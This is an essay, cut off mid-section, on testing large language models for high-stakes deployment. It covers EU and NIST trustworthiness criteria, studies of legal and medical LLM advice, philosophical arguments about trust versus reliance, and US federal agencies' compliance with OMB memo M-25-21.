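# Trust as a condition for deploying large language models: testing transparency, human oversight, legal compliance and robustness separately

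## What trust, reliability and trustworthiness mean for a language model

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that learns from large collections of text and produces answers, documents or actions from written instructions. An office can use one to summarise a case file, draft a letter, compare options or carry out a task from start to finish. Some uses are high-stakes, meaning an error can seriously affect someone's health, safety, rights, livelihood or liberty. A common view in AI policy is that an organisation should use an LLM for high-stakes work only if people can trust the model, and that trust requires more than accurate information. However, engineers, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers mean different things by "trust".

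### The model and the system around it

An LLM is a very large network of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Eigner and Händler (2024), in *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, put the count at hundreds of billions or more. They divide human decision-making into three phases described by the economist Herbert Simon: gathering facts about a problem, laying out the options, and choosing among them. An LLM can help in every phase, but in the arrangement they study, the person still makes the final choice. Many newer systems also act without waiting for a person to decide.

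The model is only one part of the system an organisation uses. The provider, which develops and supplies the model or system, usually adds standing instructions and safety filters. The deployer, which puts the system to work, adds its own instructions, documents, software connections, staff and procedures. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting changes to a program without testing them. Adding a line to its standing instructions that tells it to run the tests first changes this behaviour, even though the model's parameters stay the same.

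So a good test result for a model is only limited evidence about a system that uses it. Two hospitals could use the same LLM to summarise patient records. At one, a doctor checks each summary against the record, while the other sends the summaries straight to the ward. A test of the model would give both hospitals the same score.

### Four words that come apart

Suppose a driver asks a mechanic whether the brakes will last until summer. The mechanic says yes, and puts the odds at nine in ten.

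*Reliability of information* is how often the mechanic's statements are right and how well the mechanic's stated confidence matches that rate. If, for example, answers given with "nine in ten" confidence are right only six times in ten, the mechanic is overconfident and the driver is taking a larger risk than it seems.

*Reliance* means acting on the expectation that a thing will perform, as the driver then does by driving off. It needs no moral attitude, so people can rely on a ladder in the same way.

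On most philosophical accounts, *trust* is reliance plus something more. A driver who trusts a mechanic also believes that the mechanic means well or feels bound to be honest even when selling new brakes would pay better.

*Trustworthiness* is a property of the mechanic and the garage. It is whatever would justify the driver's trust or reliance, such as skill, honest records, and a garage that pays for its own mistakes.

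Trust, reliability and trustworthiness can each be present without the others. A driver can trust a mechanic who is charming but incompetent. A driver can also rely on a mechanic without trusting him, because a second garage has checked the same brakes. And a mechanic who never took the wheels off may still be right about the brakes this time, but that doesn't make him any more trustworthy.

The same four words apply to an LLM, but philosophers dispute whether software can have the good will or commitment that trust seems to require. A deployer can examine trustworthiness without settling that dispute. Pu and colleagues define trustworthiness as whether reliance on a system is justified for its intended use. Relying on the same system might be justified for drafting appointment reminders but not for working out doses.

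### Where the separate tests come from

The idea of testing several properties separately owes most to a set of European ethics guidelines for AI. According to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and asked it to write the guidelines. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text in April 2019.

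The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) require trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, where "robust" covers both the technology and its social setting. The AI Standards Hub, a British standards body, describes each component as "necessary but not sufficient" in its summary of the same title. A lawful system can still be unfair, and a well-intentioned one can still do harm when it fails. Under the guidelines, society should try to align the components when they conflict, but this gives little help to a hospital that must soon decide whether to use a model.

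The expert group then broke the three components into seven requirements:

- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions, and someone can watch the system and step in.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system withstands faults and attacks, has a fallback plan, and gives accurate, reliable and reproducible results.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the organisation protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it.
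- **Transparency:** people know that they are dealing with an AI system, know its limits, can trace what it did and can get an explanation suited to them.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and is open to people with disabilities.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** the benefits reach everyone, including future generations, at an acceptable cost to the environment.
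- **Accountability:** someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress.

Accuracy, the property most people think of first, is only part of one of the seven items. In July 2020, after a trial with volunteers, the group turned the list into a checklist that developers and deployers fill in for their own systems. Neither the guidelines nor the checklist is binding, but the EU's AI Act, which is binding, refers to the guidelines.

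The US list came four years later, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST treats the first, that a system is valid and reliable, as the base for the other six: safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes controlling harmful bias. NIST's definitions are more exact than the European ones, but its definition of "reliable" can mislead. A reliable system, for NIST, does its job without breaking down, over a stated period and in stated conditions. That covers the system's whole operation, so it is a wider idea than how often the system's statements are true.

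The two lists overlap heavily but encourage different decisions. If each European component is necessary, a system that fails one is not trustworthy. NIST describes trustworthiness as a spectrum, says that some characteristics matter more than others in a given setting, and expects organisations to make trade-offs. For instance, when data are sparse, a technique that protects privacy can make a system less accurate. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment. But it also says that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which is close to the European position.

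The American list of seven characteristics is also changing. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) now carries a notice that it is being revised and that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for comment, titled SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 ("SI" stands for super intelligence). A contract that uses the seven characteristics should therefore specify version 1.0 of the framework.

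Both lists cover all kinds of AI. TrustLLM, a 2024 research framework and benchmark, was an early attempt at a similar list for LLMs. According to Pu and colleagues, its eight dimensions are truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. The models of 2024 are long out of date, and the list is now mainly of interest for what it includes and omits.

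A deployer who wants to run separate tests has to put each of these items somewhere. Five tests will hold nearly all of them, once the deployer has measured the reliability of the system's information:

| Test | European Commission | NIST | TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measurement: reliability of information | Accuracy (part of technical robustness) | Valid and reliable | Truthfulness |
| Transparency | Transparency | Transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency |
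| Human oversight | Human agency and oversight | No separate item | No separate item |
| Legal compliance | "Lawful"; privacy and data governance; accountability | Privacy-enhanced; accountable | Privacy; accountability |
| Technical robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Safe; secure and resilient | Robustness |
| Ethical robustness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fairness; machine ethics; safety |

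Some of these placements are debatable. Privacy is under legal compliance because data protection law already sets out duties that a tester can check, although an attack that extracts personal data from a system is a matter for technical robustness. Fairness is placed elsewhere because discrimination law covers only some unfair treatment. A system can also answer worse when a question is in dialect or broken English, and finding that requires testing how it behaves across people and phrasings. Accountability is under legal compliance because it concerns who is answerable and how an injured person gets redress, while the records that make an audit possible belong with transparency. Safety appears in two rows because the word covers both harm from a system breaking down and harm from a working system giving someone dangerous help. Societal and environmental well-being has no row because it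 concerns whether a use is worth having at all, which testing the system cannot determine.

The oversight row has empty cells. A provider could report excellent scores on all eight TrustLLM dimensions without anyone having checked whether staff can notice an error and stop it. NIST mentions human intervention in its account of safety, but does not list it as a separate characteristic.

NIST also warns that dealing with the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, because each affects the others. Separate tests are good at showing what is wrong, but somebody still has to read the results together.

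### Eighteen definitions

The research literature is much further from agreement than the three official or semi-official lists might suggest. In *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and mapped 2,006 works on trust or ethics in LLMs and other generative AI. The number of works per year grew from 3 in 2019 to 1,434 in 2024. They found 18 different definitions of trust or trustworthiness.

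The 18 definitions came not from all 2,006 papers but from the 68 with a word beginning with "trust" in the abstract, which the team read by hand. Only 18 of those 68 offered a definition, and several did so by implication. The search also left out preprints, where much work on LLMs first appears. The 18 definitions are therefore better read as a sign of disagreement than as a full count, and a wider reading would probably find more.

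The definitions differ in meaning as well as wording. One paper defines trustworthiness as resilience under attack, and another as the ability to recognise that there is too little evidence to answer a question. Others define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as belief that a statement is accurate. Six of the 18 papers build on Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman's 1995 model of trust between people at work, whose three parts are ability, benevolence and integrity. One of those six cautions that talk of benevolence risks treating technology as a person. When Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues counted the terms that went with the definitions, transparency came up 12 times, explainability and reliability 9 times each, fairness 5 and robustness 4.

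For someone writing a test, the most important distinction is between definitions that describe the system and definitions that describe the user. Roughly half of the 18 describe a state of mind, such as belief, confidence or willingness. A questionnaire can measure that, but a high score may reflect too much trust. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues report a distinction between over-trust, in which users think a system more capable than it is, and under-trust, in which they dismiss help that would have been useful. Over-trust contributes to what Eigner and Händler call over-reliance, the failure to correct wrong advice from an AI system. A survey could find that 95 per cent of nurses trust a tool (an invented figure) whether the tool is very good or dangerous.

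The other consequence, which probably matters more often, is that "the system must be trustworthy" cannot serve as a test criterion, because two providers can both claim to meet it based on entirely different measurements. A usable criterion specifies the property, the use, how the property is measured and what result counts as a pass.

### What a gate is

A gate is a rule that a system may not be used until it has passed stated tests. The European checklist of 2020 contains many of the right questions, but it is not a gate, because an organisation can fill it in, find serious gaps and still deploy the system. NIST advises basing the decision to deploy on an assessment of the trustworthiness characteristics in context, along with risks, impacts, costs and benefits, so a large enough benefit can outweigh a poor result.

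An average score can hide a failure on one test. In a hypothetical example, a benefits office scores an LLM out of 100 on five tests, with 80 as the pass mark. The system gets 95 on four of them and 40 on human oversight, because the caseworkers have no practical way to reverse its decisions. The average is 84, so the office will deploy the system unless it requires a pass on every test.

A gate can produce a false pass, which approves a system the organisation should have stopped, or a false refusal, which stops one it should have approved. Raising the pass mark usually reduces false passes and increases false refusals, so a deployer who sets the mark is also deciding, knowingly or not, which mistake is worse. Because the tests examine a system in a particular use, a pass covers only that use. If the office later swaps the model, rewrites its instructions or removes the caseworker who reviews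 the output, it is running an untested system.

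## Why accurate answers are not enough, and the reply that reliability is all we need

A gate with several tests costs more than a gate with one, so a deployer may reasonably ask why a good accuracy score isn't enough. The argument against stopping there has six steps:

1. An organisation should put an LLM to high-stakes use only if it has good grounds to expect that the use will not seriously harm or wrong the people it affects.
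2. An accuracy score is the share of a system's answers that match a list of correct ones.
3. An answer can match the list and still be unsupported, impossible to check, drawn from unlawfully obtained data, available only to some of the people who need it, or wrongly acted on.
4. Any of these faults can harm or wrong someone even though the answer is correct.
5. A high accuracy score is compatible with all of them.
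6. So an accuracy score cannot settle whether to deploy the system.

Suppose a tenant asks an advice service whether the landlord may raise the rent next month, and the right answer is no. The system may answer correctly but rely on another state's law. It may cite no source, leaving the tenant with nothing to show a tribunal, or it may have used another tenant's confidential file. It may perform much worse in Vietnamese than in English while its overall score stays high. The tenant may also take "no" to mean that no rent is due.

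The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt, because a tenant who gets an unsupported answer that is right may have lost nothing this time. But nobody in the conversation knows that the answer is right, and a system that reaches it through the wrong statute will give a wrong answer as soon as the two statutes differ. The fifth premise is logically sound, but it matters in practice only if systems with good scores often have these faults.

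### Right answers that fail on other grounds

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, put questions about renting a home in New South Wales, Australia, to five versions of one system. Every version used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the versions differed only in the safeguards around it. The simplest retrieved legal material and wrote an answer. Each later version added a safeguard:

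- a check that the material came from the right jurisdiction, kind of tenancy and topic;
- a cautious draft built from selected evidence before the model wrote anything;
- a comparison of each important statement with its cited source;
- a choice between answering, asking for a missing fact, declining, and referring the person to someone who could help.

The team used 1,700 of the benchmark's 2,000 questions to build and tune the system and kept 300 for the final test. Closely related questions were always kept in the same set. Two legal experts independently graded the responses to the 300 test questions. Their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

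The experts graded the law, the evidence and the decision to answer. Evidence passed only if the source existed, applied to the case and supported the claim. They also recorded "hard failures", which include materially wrong law, an invented citation, an unsupported deadline or amount, and answering when the system should have asked or declined. A response then received a score of

τ = (1 − h) × z₁ × z₂ × z₃

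where h is 1 if the response contains any hard failure and 0 if not, and each z is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail on the law, the evidence and the decision. (A proper refusal needs no legal conclusion, so the formula leaves out whatever the case doesn't require.) Because the terms multiply, one zero makes the whole score zero. It is a gate applied to a single response.

| Version of the system | Accurate answers | Trustworthy responses | Hard failures | Claims with full support | Expected choice to answer, ask, decline or refer |
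|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 82.3% | 58.7% | 20.7% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| + check of jurisdiction and topic | 83.0% | 65.7% | 15.7% | 77.8% | 68.7% |
| + draft from evidence | 83.7% | 72.0% | 11.7% | 84.5% | 69.0% |
| + comparison with sources | 83.7% | 78.0% | 8.0% | 91.2% | 69.0% |
| + choice not to answer | 84.0% | 82.3% | 5.7% | 92.0% | 88.7% |

Correct answers rose from 247 to 252, a difference that could be due to chance, while trustworthy responses rose from 176 to 247 and hard failures fell from 62 to 17. In the simplest version, at least 71 of the 300 responses were correct but not trustworthy.

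The last two columns show that supporting claims with evidence and judging when to answer are separate abilities. Three safeguards raised the share of supported claims by 21 points but hardly changed how often the system made the expected choice. The final safeguard made the expected choice more frequent but hardly changed the share of supported claims.

In the fourth version, 78 per cent of responses passed as trustworthy, but only 69 per cent made the expected choice, which a pass is supposed to require. The graders presumably accepted some other choices, but Liang and colleagues do not explain when. The finding about when to answer is therefore less firm than the finding about evidence.

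Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and is tiny by current standards, so none of these percentages describes today's leading models. The questions were also tidier than real tenants' stories, and nobody measured what a tenant would have done next. The method still carries over, as does the warning that a deployer comparing these five versions on accuracy alone would have thought them much the same. Even the best version failed seriously in about one in 18 responses, and the rate varied by topic, from 3.4 per cent on the condition of the property to 9.1 per cent on access, privacy and protection.

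### Right answers that people cannot use

The experts in Sydney graded what the system wrote. At Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, graded what people did with it. (A version from 2025 has the title *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.)

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person should consider. The team then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, asked them to imagine facing a scenario at home, and assigned them at random to one of four groups. Three groups each consulted a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.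 Each group supplied 600 responses.

Given the full scenario and no human user, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users. The two groups did about equally well at deciding what to do next, with only 43 per cent of all responses correct.

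In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of cases, well below 95, partly because users left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the team read closely, the user's first message gave only part of what was needed. Users then missed roughly half of the relevant conditions that the models did mention. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The models' advice was also sometimes inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

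None of the cheaper tests predicted this. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and some scores above 80 per cent corresponded to results below 20 per cent with real users. When they replaced the human participants with LLMs playing patients, the simulated patients did better, and their results correlated only weakly with those of the human participants. A deployer who tests a public service on simulated users, which is quick and cheap, should expect better results than real users will get.

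The experiment shows that a model's score can be a very poor guide to results for the people using it, and a deployer can learn those results only by testing with such people. It doesn't prove that a highly accurate system will fail in public hands. The participants were not ill, and the models are now old. Newer ones may well ask better follow-up questions. The models tested were also not excellent at the whole task even without a user, as they chose the right action only 56.3 per cent of the time.

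### Knowing an answer and guessing one

A plain accuracy score also doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an admission of ignorance. A tester can separate the two by taking the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculating the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. This share is the model's guessing rate.

Recognising when not to answer is a separate skill from answering accurately. Liang and colleagues point to AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests this skill with questions that have no answer or leave out a necessary fact. Even strong models can fail to recognise such questions.

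Suppose that two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly (the figures here are invented). On the other 40, the first model guesses 60 per cent of the time, so it gives 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 questions. The second guesses 5 per cent of the time, so it gives 2 wrong answers and declines to answer 38. The two models have the same accuracy, but when the first gives an answer it is right about 71 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for the second.

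A model can lower its guessing rate by declining to answer, but a model that declines every question is useless. The guessing rate also measures only part of reliability of information. A tester still has to check whether the model's stated confidence is accurate, by collecting all the answers it gave with, say, 90 per cent confidence and counting how many were right.

### The case for reliability and nothing more

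Someone can accept all of this evidence and still object to talking about trust. They might argue that accuracy was a crude measure, that we need a better measure of reliability, and that adding "trust" to the list would only cause confusion.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues on philosophical grounds against the European expert group's use of the term "trustworthy AI". It distinguishes three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do as expected. On the affective account, it means expecting them to act out of good will towards you. On the normative account, it means expecting them to do what they ought to do, and blaming them if they don't. All three involve confidence in someone, a belief in their competence, and vulnerability to what they do. Only the affective and normative accounts allow for betrayal, because they make trust depend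 on why the other person acts.

Ryan grants that AI can meet the shared conditions, since we can be confident in it, think it competent and be vulnerable to its errors. But software feels nothing about our counting on it and cannot bear responsibility, so it does not satisfy either account that involves a motive. Ryan argues that the remaining account, the rational one, describes reliance rather than trust. A sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears the courts is reliable as long as the courts do their job. The women can predict his behaviour without trusting him. If he started treating them badly, they might be disappointed, but they couldn't say that he had betrayed them.

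Ryan's more practical worry is that a manufacturer who has sold a car as trustworthy could blame the car itself if its software causes a crash. Ryan wants responsibility to stay with those who develop and use the technology. A customer can trust eBay, the company, to deal fairly with fraud, while merely relying on its algorithms to work.

Ryan was writing about narrow AI, built for limited tasks, and today's LLMs have a far wider range. But the objection is about feeling and responsibility, and being able to do more tasks doesn't by itself make a system capable of either.

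The philosophers John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy go further and argue that we wouldn't need morally trustworthy AI even if we could build it. They state this conclusion in the subtitle of a 2024 paper that Dorsch lists in *John's Research*: "Why We Don't Need Morally Trustworthy AI and Communicating Reliability is Enough".

According to the argument that reliability is all we need, we rely on good character when there is no track record. For example, a parent may leave a baby for an hour with a neighbour who has never looked after one, because the neighbour is kind and careful. A system that has worked through thousands of cases with known answers has a track record, so we do not need to rely on its character.

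Even if the system had a conscience, that would not help a social worker decide whether its estimate of the danger to a particular child was right. Knowing how often such estimates are right would help, as would an explanation of which facts produced this one and how it would change if one of them were different. Developers can provide all of this without giving the system a conscience.

The reply that reliability is all we need is strong, and it weakens the two studies as objections. We can measure how often sources support a model's claims, how often the model declines to answer and how often real users succeed. Neither team had to judge the software's intentions, and a defender of reliability can say that the Sydney team measured the reliability of whole responses and the Oxford team measured the reliability of a person and a model together.

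### Where a reliability score runs out

A score describes only the cases it was measured on, and the next case is always a little different. The law may have changed since the test. The test may have included few people like the current user, or no one trying to trick the system.

Anyone who relies on a score also relies on the competence and honesty of the people who chose it. In the lease study, accuracy and the stricter measure gave very different results for the same five versions, and a reader cannot tell from an accuracy figure of 84 per cent that it is the wrong figure to look at.

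LLMs make the difficulty worse. A tester can measure how well a tool estimates danger to children if that is all the tool does, but staff will use an LLM for whatever it seems able to do, including tasks nobody thought of during testing. A general knowledge score is little help in predicting how well the system will handle tenancy law, and even testing it on tenancy law reveals little about how it will respond to a tenant who mentions suicide. For such untested uses there is again no track record, which is why trust was needed in the first place.

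We could expect a system with real moral sensitivity, if one were possible, to act decently in situations that nobody had tested. This would have some value even in a system with good scores, so it is too strong to call moral sensitivity unnecessary. But a deployer has no accepted way to establish that a system has it, and so can't base a decision on it. The deployer can confine the LLM to tasks with a measured record, and can find out who chose the measurements and whether they stood to gain from the result. Whether they stood to gain is a question of trust in the full sense, but of trust in those people rather than in the LLM.

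### Trust as doing without checks

Some philosophers reject the assumption that trust must involve good will. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) survey the debate and find several ways that trust could apply to AI. Some writers credit AI with a minimal kind of agency. Others say that we are really trusting the designers, or that we can have moral expectations of a system that its designers are obliged to meet.

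*In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) defines "simple trust" as a willingness to rely on something without gathering further information about whether it deserves to be relied on. "Reflective trust" is the belief that it does, and the full form of trust combines the two. A nurse who acts on a dose alert without looking it up shows simple trust. A nurse who thinks well of the tool after reading the evidence for it, but still looks up every dose, shows only reflective trust. Neither kind of trust requires the nurse to imagine that the tool cares about patients.

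Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, turns this into three requirements for reliance. It should be appropriate, meaning the user follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong; efficient in time and effort; and calibrated, meaning it rests on what the system can actually do. In Ferrario's example, a lung specialist called Bob uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Bob follows and overrules it at the right times, but only after studying the documentation, interrupting colleagues for second opinions and having an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues do equally well with far less effort. On Ferrario's account, they trust the system more, because trust increases with confidence and decreases with checking.

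This will not convince Ryan, who could reply that reliance without checking is still reliance. That part of the disagreement seems to be about wording. But the account does show that accuracy scores leave out the time spent checking. If doctors need ten minutes to check a summary they could write in eight (invented figures), it is no use to them, however accurate it is.

By this measure, ward staff who have stopped checking a bad tool show a great deal of trust, when they may only have slipped into automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output against the evidence. Calibration separates justified trust from this bias. In a 2024 article, Ferrario treats a system's trustworthiness as relative to a time and distinguishes actual from perceived trustworthiness. So staff need grounds for their confidence, and grounds that were good last year may no longer be good.

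### Whether the label matters

If the word "trustworthy" misleads people, a deployer has a practical reason to drop it. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, tested whether it does in an online study of 478 people. Each participant read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", judged three short stories about AI that assists drivers, and answered eight questions about the technology.

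The label had no detectable effect on how much people blamed the AI or held it accountable, how confident they felt about driving with it or learning to do so, or whether they intended to use it. People who had read about trustworthy AI were more likely to agree that automotive AI cares about our well-being, and slightly more likely to think it would be easy to learn.

The result about ease of learning is weak because it only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048), and with eight questions such a result can easily occur by chance. The result about caring is much stronger (p = 0.003) but has a flaw, as Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge. The "trustworthy" group had read in the study's text that such AI should care about ethical norms, so some participants may simply have repeated this.

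The experiment therefore slightly supports the worry that the word makes people treat software as a person, but doesn't support the worry that it shifts blame onto the machine. It didn't measure whether people blamed the manufacturer, which was Ryan's concern. It also dealt with driving aids, and people may have stronger feelings about an LLM that chats in the first person. In the Oxford study, one participant justified a medical decision by saying the AI had seemed pretty confident.

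Dropping "trustworthy" would at least do little harm, since "reliable" put nobody off. But the philosophers haven't entirely given up the word. Dorsch lists a forthcoming paper, written with Moll and Deroy, that calls for "epistemically, not morally" trustworthy AI.

### Which tests survive the change of words

If a deployer replaces "trust" with "justified reliance", some considerations do become irrelevant. Nobody has to establish that the system is benevolent, and a survey showing that staff trust it no longer counts in its favour.

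Most of the tests still apply if all we need is justified reliance. That reliance depends on reliable information. It also depends on technical robustness, because a good record under normal conditions doesn't justify relying on a system under attack. Human oversight still needs testing wherever the plan depends on a person catching errors, and the Oxford results are a reason to measure the person and the system together.

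Transparency is also still needed, though perhaps in a reduced form. Durán and Pozzi describe two ways of justifying reliance on an algorithm. The first is to reveal its inner workings. The second, computational reliabilism, is to use outside indicators, such as technical robustness and agreement with established scientific practice, even if the workings stay hidden. A deployer who uses the second does not need a full account of how the model reached its answer, but users still need to know that they are dealing with an AI and where it tends to fail, because otherwise they cannot tell when to overrule it.

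Whether legal compliance and ethical robustness are also required is harder to decide, because it depends on whose reliance has to be justified. In an invented case, a benefits office uses an LLM that is right 97 per cent of the time, but nearly all its errors fall on claimants who write poor English. The office might find it entirely reasonable to rely on the system, but the claimants never chose to. If "justified" means only that the system will probably do the job for the organisation using it, then fairness and much of the law are no longer conditions for deployment. If it means that the office could defend its reliance to the people who bear the errors, both tests still apply. A deployer who prefers to speak of reliance rather than trust should write that second meaning into its deployment rule.

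## Deciding which uses must pass the tests

Before testing an LLM, a deployer has to decide whether the use is high-stakes. That depends much more on what people will do with the output than on which model the deployer buys. An office that uses an LLM to tidy up meeting agendas, for example, doesn't need to run five tests on it.

### Describing the use

A description of the use should cover who the output affects, what it determines, what happens when it is wrong, and how staff do the work today without AI. Suppose a city housing office wants an LLM to read applications for emergency housing, summarise them, and mark each one urgent or routine. Caseworkers will still decide every case.

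The output affects the applicants, most of whom will never learn that the tool exists. Although the tool formally decides nothing, caseworkers read the applications it marks as urgent first, so its marks determine who waits. If the LLM wrongly marks a family as routine, they may spend six weeks sleeping in a car, and the office may never find out why. If it wrongly marks a family as urgent, a caseworker loses ten minutes. The clerk who currently does the sorting also misses some families.

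This is a high-stakes use, even though a person makes every decision, because a sorting error could leave a family in a car for six weeks. The harm is the same whether the clerk or the LLM makes the error, so the clerk's mistakes don't lower the stakes. But the office can use the clerk's error rate to judge how well the LLM must do to be an improvement, and what applicants lose if testing drags on.

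If caseworkers later start asking the same LLM to draft refusal letters, the office needs a new description.

### The US federal rule

The US government has applied a rule of this kind to thousands of uses. Russell Vought set out the rule in a memo numbered M-25-21 and titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). He directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how federal agencies are run.

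Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and similar programmes;
- access to critical government services;
- health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
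- strategic assets, including sensitive government information.

A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so a federal version of the housing office couldn't escape the rule just because caseworkers oversee its decisions. The wording is also "a principal basis", which allows for more than one. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an otherwise careful analysis, gives the standard as "the principal basis", which is narrower.

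Vought also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers, deciding who gets benefits or loans, detecting fraud against government services, and hiring or firing federal staff. (The EU's AI Act also relies on a list of "high-risk" uses.) An official who decides a listed use doesn't meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can reverse that decision at any time, and the agency must publish a summary of it with the reasons.

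For every high-impact use, an agency must carry out seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results. An agency that can't see the model or its data must test from the outside, for instance by sending queries and studying the answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering the purpose, the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the data, the costs, and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
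3. Monitor the system for poor performance and harm after deployment.
4. Train the people who operate it, and assess them.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Collect feedback from users and the public, and use it.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document all seven. They then had to safely discontinue any high-impact use that did not comply.

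The memo allows two exceptions. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer has certified it, the agency tracks the certification centrally, people can opt in and out when possible, and the agency still applies the minimum practices where practicable. A waiver exempts a particular system from one or more of the practices. The chief AI officer can grant one only after finding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede the agency's critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

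The memo sets no pass marks. Agencies must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs below "an appropriate level", but each agency decides what that level is. An agency that tests a system, gets a mediocre result and signs to accept the risk may well have complied. The federal rule therefore strictly requires agencies to do the work but gives them wide latitude over how well a system must perform.

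### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings found that 445 of them (12.3 per cent) were labelled high-impact. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April and compared the answers with the inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

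| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses; returned four uses to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use (a tool that removes personal information); said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring plans unfinished and no completed independent review |
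| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records-management system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
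| General Services Administration | Reported no terminations; its inventory gave no risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Had identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory and no reply |

Veterans Affairs offers the best evidence that the gate had any effect. Although it had labelled 59 per cent of its inventory high-impact, far more than most agencies, it produced an entry for each deployed use and took four out of operation. But a completed entry doesn't prove that anyone did the work well. NASA told reporters that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed two of them as unfinished.

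The relabelling at the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency may have been correct, because an office assistant such as Copilot is not obviously a principal basis for decisions about anyone. But staff can use it to tidy an email or to compare job applicants, and one label for the whole product can't be right for both uses.

One of the few waivers came from the Department of Energy, whose chief AI officer waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department classed the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. Agencies may have little reason to seek waivers when relabelling a use as not high-impact takes less paperwork and exempts it from all seven practices.

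### Uses that lost the label

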